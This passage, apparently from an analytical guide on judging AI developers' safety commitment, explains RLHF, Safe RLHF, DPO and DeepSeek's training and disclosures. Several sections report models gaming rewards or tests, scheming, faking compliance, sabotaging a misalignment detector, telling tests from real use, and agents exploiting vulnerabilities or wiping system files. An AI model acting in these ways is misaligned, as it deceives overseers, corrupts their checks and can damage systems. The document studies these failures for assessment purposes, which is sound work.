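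$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 75% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts each player's chance of winning.

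The developer fits the reward model by making the raters' choices as probable as possible under it, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{the rater's choice})$ over all pairs. A pair's term in that average is 0.29 if the model scores the preferred answer 1.1 points above the other, and 1.39 if it scores it 1.1 points below. The score therefore predicts what a particular group of raters would choose. If those raters like a confident tone, confident answers will score well, whether or not they are correct.

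### Training against the score

In the third step, the developer changes the assistant's parameters to raise its average score. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the same probability in the starting model, before this step. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

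Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and the assistant's answers $y$. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes $0.1 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.23$ off that answer's score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the same penalty in an early application of RLHF to language models. Ouyang and colleagues used it to stop the assistant from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. They also tried adding a third term, which rewards the assistant for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF had made it worse at some standard language tasks.

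For a fixed reward model, the assistant that maximises this objective is known exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". When $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in score greatly changes behaviour. If the starting model gave each of two possible answers half the time, and one scored half a point higher, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the fully trained assistant would give the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time.

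### Where safety enters

Nothing in these formulas refers to safety. The developer has to add it, for example in the instructions to the raters. Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helpfulness during training, even though users sometimes asked for something potentially harmful. They waited until the final evaluation to tell raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The training could therefore have rewarded a full answer to a harmful request.

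The researchers had also asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent material, or insulted a protected group. Some questions covered harmful advice and encouragement of terrorism, but most would suit any company with a customer-service chatbot.

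The choice of prompts matters just as much. Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from OpenAI's customers, who mostly wanted it to write text, answer questions and brainstorm. A reward model trained on such prompts has few examples of how to score an answer about growing a pathogen or disabling a power grid. To fill this gap, developers have people try to provoke harmful output (red-teaming) and add the successful attacks to the training prompts.

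A developer can also train a second model to score harm and subtract its weighted score from the first model's score, $R$. Let $C(x,y)$ be the harm score, positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the developer puts on harm. The developer then trains the assistant on $R - \lambda C$.

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wireless network. Answer A gives working instructions, while answer B declines and explains how to secure one's own network. A scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and B scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harm.

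| Weight on harm ($\lambda$) | Combined score of A | Combined score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | B |

The choice reverses when $\lambda$ passes two-thirds. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, an assistant fully trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the break-in instructions 99.3% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives them about once in 22,000 attempts. A developer using either value could truthfully say that it used RLHF with a separate score for harm.

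### Safe RLHF and the limit on harm

A developer can set a limit on harm and let training determine the weight, instead of choosing the weight directly. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University developed this approach in *Safe RLHF*. Raters judged each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, for instance, a full answer is rated more helpful and a refusal more harmless.

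The safe-or-unsafe labels are necessary because comparisons alone can't support a limit. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every harm score would leave its predictions unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the harm model to put unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, as well as to predict which answer in a pair raters found more harmful. Their objective is

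$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where $d$ is a number the developer chooses to make the limit tighter or looser. To solve it, the training process alternates between two updates. It adjusts the assistant to increase $R - \lambda C$, and then it adjusts $\lambda$, raising it if average harm is over the limit and lowering it if there is room to spare.

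In the wireless-network example, let $p$ be the probability that the assistant gives answer A, the break-in instructions. Average harm is $2p - (1-p)$, or $3p - 1$. With $d = 0$, the assistant meets the limit if $p$ is at most a third. It maximises helpfulness by giving answer A a third of the time, and $\lambda$ settles at two-thirds, the weight at which the two answers score equally. Raising $d$ to 0.7 reduces $p$ to 10%, and raising it to 1 rules out A.

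The limit applies to an average, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be harmless, but switched to the average because the stricter constraint is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. An average may be good enough for rude or biased output, but it is a poor fit for severe misuse, because one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could do damage that no number of harmless answers would offset.

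Human raters found that Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the test prompts before Safe RLHF and 2.45% after three rounds of it. They also found the final model more helpful. The researchers compared their method with seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety while worsening the other, and even the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

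In another test, they asked raters for a single overall preference instead of two separate ones and trained a model on the results. Its helpfulness improved noticeably, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Raters also agreed less often (61.65%, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety). How a developer words the question to its raters can therefore change how safe the model becomes, even if the rest of the process stays the same.

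These results cover a narrow range of conditions, since the conversations had only one turn and some of the test prompts came from the same red-teaming as the training prompts. Dai and colleagues introduce the problem by citing discrimination, misinformation and violations of social norms. The method limits only what its raters count as harm, so a developer could copy all of it and still have done nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control.

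Later researchers have tried to make the limit more reliable or apply it at a different stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high probability. The guarantee still covers only the harm score, so its value depends on how accurately the scoring model measures harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between helpfulness and harm while the assistant is writing its answer, without changing the assistant's parameters. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it could therefore leave the safeguard out.

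### What other fine-tuning methods reward

A developer that doesn't mention RLHF may be using a method with much the same objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best possible assistant given above, which implies that an answer's score equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a quantity that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That quantity cancels when two scores are compared, so the developer can put the assistant's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula:

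$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' choices under this formula, so DPO rewards the same thing as RLHF. Switching between them is an engineering decision and carries almost no information about commitment. SafeDPO is a version of DPO with a harm constraint.

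Constitutional AI changes who judges the answers. As Delaney and colleagues describe it, AI models evaluate them against a fixed set of written standards, the constitution. The objective rewards answers that the judging model considers consistent with those standards. An instruction to be polite and an instruction never to resist shutdown would go through the same process, so the objective's value for frontier safety depends on what the standards cover. It also depends on whether the judging model can recognise a violation.

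Training on a written specification is similar to RLHF, but the model learns the rules themselves. The developer writes a document on how the model should act, called a behaviour specification, and trains the model to apply it when reasoning about a request. A grader rewards answers that comply. This can produce more consistent behaviour than training on thousands of separate human choices, and outsiders can read the rules if the developer publishes them. But the objective rewards apparent compliance, and the grader may miss a violation that leaves no trace in the answer.

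Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need a judge of quality. The developer gives the model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests, and rewards it for the right result regardless of how it got there. A model that tampers with the tests gets the same reward as one that completes the program, unless the developer checks for tampering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. A developer may therefore do a lot of fine-tuning that has nothing to do with safety, so the word "fine-tuning" in its publications is no better evidence of commitment than "RLHF".

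### Why the use of RLHF is weak evidence

RLHF has a history as safety research. Christiano and colleagues wrote that communicating people's actual goals to AI systems would help with concerns that the systems' objectives don't match human values. They tested the idea on video games and simulated robots, so the work had no obvious product to improve. Someone assessing AI developers in 2017 could reasonably have treated work on RLHF as a sign of interest in long-term safety.

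InstructGPT clearly showed the commercial value of RLHF. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source. The safety gains were smaller. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, and it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias.

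*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that by 2023 RLHF had become the main method OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used to fine-tune language models before release.

The use of RLHF therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the invented 1.03 in the earlier example, and barely helps distinguish one company from another.

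A good defence of the original RLHF research is that it laid a foundation for more ambitious safety methods. Debate between AI systems, for instance, also needs a way to train a model on judgements that are expensive to collect, and researchers may have to build the simple version before they can find out where it fails. This defence gives little support to a company that adopted RLHF once it was standard, unless the company went on to work on some of those harder methods.

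### What differences in the objective can reveal

The better objection is that "uses RLHF" is too coarse a description. In the wireless-network example, two developers used the same method and behaved in opposite ways. An outsider who could see the weights, the prompts and the raters' instructions might be able to tell committed developers from uncommitted ones quite well.

Some details of the objective would still be weak evidence of commitment to frontier safety. If a separate harm score covers only abuse, falsehood and illegal content, an uncommitted developer has good reason to build it, even if it makes the model less helpful. A bank that wants a chatbot for its website, for example, will pay for a model that never insults anyone. A strict limit on such output is weak evidence for the same reason.

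The details of a fine-tuning objective become informative when refusing harmful requests loses the developer business. Security professionals pay for models that find and exploit software flaws, and biologists pay for detailed laboratory advice. A developer that trains its model to withhold the most dangerous part of that help will annoy some legitimate customers and may lose them to a rival. If 60% of committed developers and 20% of uncommitted ones would accept that loss, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an assessor who began with a 25% probability of commitment would end with 50%. Laws and fear of scandal could also lead a purely commercial developer to accept the loss, so the 20% might be too low for a company that faces strict regulation.

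Lost performance is another possible sign of commitment to safety. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training lowered performance on other tasks, a drop they call an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing in ordinary text. A safety measure is better evidence of commitment while it still causes a large drop in performance.

Dai and colleagues paid their crowdworkers an estimated 7 to 9 dollars an hour, roughly double the local average, but a specialist who can tell whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen costs far more. Developers also hire scientists to improve their models' scientific answers, so the number of experts on the payroll isn't enough to show a commitment to safety. An assessor would also need to know whether the developer asked those experts to judge how dangerous the answers were or how good they were.

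All of this assumes that outsiders can find out what the objective rewards. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose, and saying only that a model has gone through "safety RLHF" leaves out nearly all the relevant details.

### What this training can't secure

Even when a developer puts a heavy weight on severe harm, RLHF can reward only what the raters notice. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had unlimited time to check summaries written by a model, yet missed more than half of the critical errors. People also overlook security flaws in code that an AI assistant has helped to write. Researchers once used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only a flat image. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

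Raters can recognise some frontier risks more easily than others. An ordinary contractor can usually see that a user is asking for help with a chemical weapon and mark a refusal as the better answer, but would find it much harder to spot one deliberate weakness in a thousand lines of competent code. RLHF is therefore more useful against open requests for misuse than against a model quietly working towards a different goal. This gap is likely to widen as models take on longer tasks. In 2017, raters needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour.

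The reward model adds errors of its own. In the InstructGPT experiments, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70%. Much of the shortfall reflects disagreement among the raters, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. These errors become more common during training, because training reinforces any answer that the reward model scores too highly.

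Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's answers uses a trick, such as a confident tone that hides a mistake, and the trick earns one point more than it should. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best possible assistant multiplies the odds of the trick by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the fully trained assistant uses it in 96% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise only about sevenfold and the trick stays below 1% of answers. But the stronger penalty also weakens every other effect of training, including the effect of a one-point reward for refusing a dangerous request.

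Developers can collect new comparisons as the assistant changes and retrain the reward model on them. Christiano and colleagues found that this kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Retraining doesn't fix mistakes that the raters keep making. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how the assistant and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. It treats reward exploitation as a general result of training very capable models against imperfect evaluators, including automatic checkers that mark mathematics and code right or wrong. Replacing human raters with such a checker therefore changes which mistakes a model can exploit, but doesn't remove the problem.

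Finally, good behaviour in training may not carry over to use, because the objective averages only over the prompts in the training set $D$. One model might always refuse to help with a cyberattack, while another refuses only when the request resembles a training prompt. If they behave identically on every prompt in $D$, they get the same reward. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaks, which put a forbidden request in a form that training didn't prepare the model for.

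Deceptive behavior is harder to detect in a model that can tell when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Safety training can also leave existing deception in place, as it did in Anthropic's 2024 experiment. The researchers planted that deception on purpose, so the result can't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

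Dai and colleagues released their data so that others could check and build on their work, but warned that someone could also use it to train a model towards harm. In the formula, this only requires changing the sign in front of $\lambda$, so that training rewards a high harm score instead of penalising it.

Casper and colleagues separate the problems that better practice could reduce from those that would need something other than RLHF. A developer can deal with careless, biased or malicious raters by paying for better selection, training and checking, but RLHF can't solve the problem that people are unable to judge work beyond their understanding. Some researchers study that problem by having a weak AI model supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Standard RLHF includes neither such experiments nor safeguards that work even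 when the raters are wrong, so a developer that funds either one gives better evidence of commitment than one that only states that its models have learned from human feedback.

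## Reading a developer's account of its fine-tuning

Developers describe their fine-tuning in a new model's technical report, system card or model card, which is a shorter page for people who want to run the model. The amount of detail varies a great deal between developers, and between documents on a single company's models. DeepSeek gives the number of training steps in which it rewarded its R1 model for safe answers. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a model card for a later DeepSeek model, lists the methods of collecting and labelling the training data as "Undisclosed".

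An assessor can ask the same six questions of any such document:

1. Which harms do the safety data cover?
2. Does safety have its own reward, or is it part of a general score for helpfulness?
3. Has the developer published a behaviour specification and trained the model on it?
4. Does the developer look for reward hacking during training and report what it finds?
5. Do the graders see the model's reasoning?
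6. Do the safeguards survive if someone else fine-tunes the model?

### Safety data and rewards

"Safety data" can cover anything from insults to nerve agents, so the categories are the first thing to look for. A list of them with a few sample prompts often shows whether the developer trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Such training is better evidence of a commitment to frontier safety than training against insults, because it can drive customers away.

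It also matters whether the data include more than conversations, because many models now work as agents, running programs and using tools for long stretches. A model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives may not have learned to stay out of servers it has no permission to access while fixing a bug. A developer worried about loss of control would need training examples in which the model acts and a grader judges the action.

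A separate reward for safety is weaker evidence of commitment. Safety suffered without one in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but a developer that only wants an inoffensive product may also build one. It helps an assessor mainly by raising answerable questions, such as which examples the developer trained it on and how much it counted in the total reward.

### Written specifications

If a model helps with a cyberattack and its developer has published no behaviour specification, an outsider can't tell whether the training failed or the developer allows such help. Publishing a specification exposes the developer to criticism, because outsiders can then point to the rule that the model broke. The best-known specifications are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with the most consistent transparency in the industry, for publishing both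 its specifications and its system prompts (standing instructions that the developer places before a conversation). A system prompt is not fine-tuning, though, so anyone who runs the model under a different prompt loses whatever safety the original one provided.

A specification has little effect on a model unless the developer trains on it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers wrote a specification against scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read the specification and reason about it before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The rate fell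 from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is informative about OpenAI because the specification dealt with loss of control, and because the company gave rates before and after training and acknowledged that rare but serious failures remained. However, the trained models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests. The models were experimental versions, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI trained its released models this way. OpenAI said only that it had taken steps to make GPT-5 less inclined to deceive, cheat or hack problems, and that these steps were imperfect.

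### Reward hacking and the model's reasoning

A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning has more reason to look for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base model and tested on the same tasks. DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3 mostly by having it imitate good answers, and had trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited the scoring 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed a similar gap, at 0.9% and 6.8%, and the pattern held for all four developers tested. The DeepSeek models differed in their whole fine-tuning process, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but it gives an outsider good reason to ask what checks for reward hacking the developer ran.

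Reward hacking can also lead to more dangerous behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to fake compliance with safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After RLHF, the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer that tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

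The researchers found that strict warnings against cheating made the wider misalignment worse. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed greatly reduced the misalignment, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with deception in general. Anthropic says it already uses this technique. An assessor therefore shouldn't give much credit for a statement like "we instructed the model not to exploit its tests" unless the developer also reports what happened to the model's other behaviour.

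A developer's reports of reward hacking are somewhat better evidence of commitment than its measures against it. A coding agent that fakes its test results is a bad product, so even a purely commercial developer would try to prevent that, but it would have less reason to publish the failures. In its technical report on how its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI lists reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. This disclosure is limited evidence of commitment, because a company explaining a public incident is under pressure to give a cause.

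Anthropic's researchers read their model's chain of thought and learned that it was planning to mislead a user. If a grader penalizes suspicious reasoning during training, the model can raise its score either by giving up such a plan or by leaving it out of its written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that its results on scheming depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

Reasoning that is hidden from graders may be rude or muddled, or switch between languages, and a developer that shows it to users will want to tidy it up. A developer that leaves it alone and explains why has put future monitoring ahead of a small improvement to the product. The explanation matters because an uncommitted developer might also leave reasoning ungraded, simply to save effort.

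### Fine-tuning by other people

The sixth question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune away their refusals. The Future of Life Institute puts its indicator for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning under current harms.

A developer can make a dangerous ability harder to restore by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the training data or by removing it afterwards. To show that this worked, its researchers have to fine-tune the model on harmful examples and report how much data and computing power they needed to bring the ability back. Doing this would be strong evidence of commitment, because it costs money, may make the model worse at legitimate biology or security work, and protects against people who aren't the developer's customers.

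Keeping the parameters private is a simpler protection, but it is also the normal way to sell access to a model, so it shows little about a company's motives. A company that lets customers fine-tune its private model still has to check what they train it to do. A staged release is an intermediate option, and AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported one for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Staging can give a developer time to find problems before wide release, but nobody can recall parameters once people have downloaded them.

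Filters on a developer's website don't apply to a downloaded model, so a technical report should distinguish the safeguards the developer trained into the model from those it added to its service.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek has published one of the more detailed accounts. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. *Nature* published the paper in September 2025, under the names of Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, and the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, divides it into four stages:

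1. DeepSeek trained its base model to imitate a small set of well-written reasoning examples.
2. It used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with fixed rules to check the answers.
3. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety.

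In the fourth stage, DeepSeek rewarded safety separately from helpfulness. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. It then sorted its general training prompts into a helpfulness set and a safety set and applied only the matching reward to each. Safe RLHF instead scores each answer for both helpfulness and harm and uses a weight to balance the two scores. DeepSeek's method doesn't penalize refusals in the safety set for being unhelpful, or answers in the helpfulness set for being harmful. The balance between helpfulness and safety therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer uses and how well it sorts them, rather than on a weight.

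DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning. If each step used 32 questions, as in the first round, those 400 steps covered 12,800 questions, some of them about mathematics or programming.

DeepSeek limited this part to 400 steps because it had found that longer training against the reward models could lead to reward hacking. The penalty for drifting from the starting model was also only 0.001 in the first round, compared with 0.1 in the earlier examples, and DeepSeek kept most of the first round's settings for the second. A penalty that small does little to restrain the model, so stopping early was a sensible precaution. More steps might have raised the model's safety scores without making it safer, so the short training is poor evidence that DeepSeek cared little about safety.

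The fourth stage also improved the product. R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers people would prefer, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while most of its mathematics and coding scores rose only slightly. DeepSeek trained for helpfulness and safety together, so an outsider can't tell how the safety reward alone affected performance, or whether the company would have accepted a significant loss.

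DeepSeek's safety model scored R1's whole response, including the reasoning. A separate reward measured how much of the reasoning was in the right language, because R1 tended to mix Chinese and English. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of performance to make the reasoning more readable. Rewarding a consistent language seems fairly harmless, but a safety score on the reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. A Chinese developer has an extra reason to grade the reasoning. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a state-backed think tank and Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and they called this a new kind of content-security risk.

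DeepSeek also warned that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its safety protections, but it released R1's parameters anyway. In its own tests, DeepSeek found R1 moderately safe by itself and safer with a separate risk-control system. Anyone running a downloaded copy would have to rebuild that system or do without it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, said that R1 had not gone through extensive safety training. It found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts and seemed substantially less safe than V3. R1 could also write jailbreaks that worked on other companies' models, so weak safeguards in one open-weight model can create problems for other models. The study's description of the training is compatible with DeepSeek's own account. The company built a safety reward and labeled data for it, but used the reward for only a small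 part of training.

### What the V4 reports add

DeepSeek changed the recipe for its next generation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each of several domains, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions. Each specialist first learns from examples and then from reinforcement learning, with reward models suited to its domain. DeepSeek then combines the specialists by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate others (the teachers). The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training lowers this quantity:

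$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \log \frac{\pi_S(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give that answer. The average reaches its minimum, zero, when the student gives every answer as often as the teacher does. If a coding specialist has learned to tamper with its tests in a tenth of its tasks, the student minimizes this average by tampering in a tenth of its own. Likewise, the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the teacher for those prompts refuses them. An assessor of a model trained this way would need to know which specialists had safety training and which teacher handled the dangerous prompts.

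DeepSeek's examples of specialist domains don't include safety. The V4 report's table of contents has headings for Chinese writing, search, white-collar tasks and coding agents, but none for safety. DeepSeek may have put safety data into the instruction-following specialist, so these omissions don't show that V4 had no safety training, but it would also be wrong to assume that DeepSeek reused R1's safety reward.

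In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash and another technical report. In the model card, DeepSeek describes the same sequence of imitation, reinforcement learning and distillation. The new report also covers reward hacking by agents. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, the company found that agents in training had occasionally used newly published software vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments. This behavior is more serious than R1's problems with its reward models, because the same actions would cause real damage outside the test environments.

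In October, Concordia AI's newsletter discussed how DeepSeek mitigates this kind of reward hacking. The value of such measures as evidence depends on what they change. Patching the test environment stops a particular exploit, but any developer would do this to keep the training run going. The model may still try the same exploit on an unpatched machine. Withholding the reward when a monitor catches an exploit can train the model to stop using exploits, or to evade the monitor. The best evidence would be a test of the finished model in new environments with an exploit that DeepSeek had not already fixed.

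DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering episode, which outsiders could hardly have discovered. In the same release, DeepSeek promotes a score of 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, ahead of every rival in its table. The missing details about safety data matter more for a model that capable than they did for R1, particularly since DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify it.

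### Comparing the accounts

The public record is thinner for Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot. The Future of Life Institute says that Alibaba is more open than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies and has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its security team. Z.ai told the Institute that its safety staff work on jailbreaks and immediate product needs. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. Such use is a relevant harm for frontier safety, but how well the curb holds depends on how Moonshot implemented it. Users could avoid a filter on Moonshot's service by running the model themselves, but they would have to retrain the model to remove a learned refusal.

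In the table, "not disclosed" means the developer left the information out, while "not done" means its account shows it did something else. A dash means the evidence above doesn't settle the question, so a dash shouldn't count for or against the developer.

| Developer | Harms covered | Separate safety reward | Behaviour specification | Reward hacking | Reasoning hidden from graders | Later fine-tuning by others |
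|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | – | Published and used in training | Reported, with a countermeasure | – | Parameters private |
| OpenAI | Deception, in an experiment | – | Published; training on a separate anti-scheming text tested | Reported | – | Parameters of main models private |
| DeepSeek (R1) | Set by internal guidelines | Yes | – | Reported | Not done | Parameters public; risk acknowledged |
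| DeepSeek (V4 and V4.1) | Not disclosed for V4-Flash | – | – | Reported for V4.1 | – | Parameters public |
| Alibaba | – | – | – | Related tendencies reported | – | Many models public |
| Z.ai | Jailbreaks and product needs | – | – | – | – | Staged release for GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | Offensive cyber use | – | – | – | – | Parameters of leading models public |

The Institute's main findings on Google DeepMind and Mistral concern subjects other than fine-tuning. It praises Google DeepMind for its watermarks and for adding misalignment to its safety framework, and tells Mistral to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Google DeepMind's framework covers testing, so it doesn't show which behavior the company rewards in fine-tuning. An assessor who filled in the table from a company's general reputation would give credit for fine-tuning that nobody outside the company had examined.

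The safest approach is to date every entry and tie it to a particular model. In DeepSeek's rows, for example, R1's separate safety reward is not definite evidence about V4. Similarly, a specification that a developer tested on an experimental model is not definite evidence about the developer's other models.

### Long and short safety sections

The most common mistake is to judge a developer's safety effort by the length of its safety section. A developer can write twenty pages about insults, privacy, bias and illegal content without mentioning a severe risk. China's compulsory content tests make this more likely. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* points out that the Communist Party's definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the tests the internet regulator sets for AI models. According to AI Safety in China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),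 a think tank under the industry ministry, has noted that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks.

Safety categories are changing, so an assessor has to read them instead of assuming what they contain. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. A Western company's report can have the same weakness as a Chinese one if most of its safety data come from complaints about rude or biased answers. One paragraph saying that chemists had labelled thousands of answers about nerve agents would be better evidence than either report.

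A short section on fine-tuning may reflect secrecy. Chow reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks without announcing the results. The claim rests on one unnamed person and concerns evaluations, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained its models against those risks. Still, a reader could easily mistake unpublished work for work that the company never did. Outside tests can hint at unreported changes in training. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that a Beijing group found an October version of V4.1-Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, though it still had serious failures.

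Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for a missing safety heading, as it is for DeepSeek's missing safety papers, when the developer is open about everything else. The V4 report is more than 50 pages long and explains how DeepSeek schedules its teacher models and stores data on disk. The missing heading should therefore lower an assessor's estimate of DeepSeek's commitment somewhat, and by more than the same omission would in a two-page model card from a company that explains nothing.

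## Judging the safety evaluations a developer publishes

A developer's account of its fine-tuning describes how it wanted a model to behave, while its evaluations show which risks it looked for and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, both published in September 2026, cover severe risks. SemiAnalysis found no Chinese counterpart that tests a frontier text model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, so DeepSeek's R1 paper in *Nature* is probably still among the most complete accounts from a Chinese company.

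### What the evaluations test

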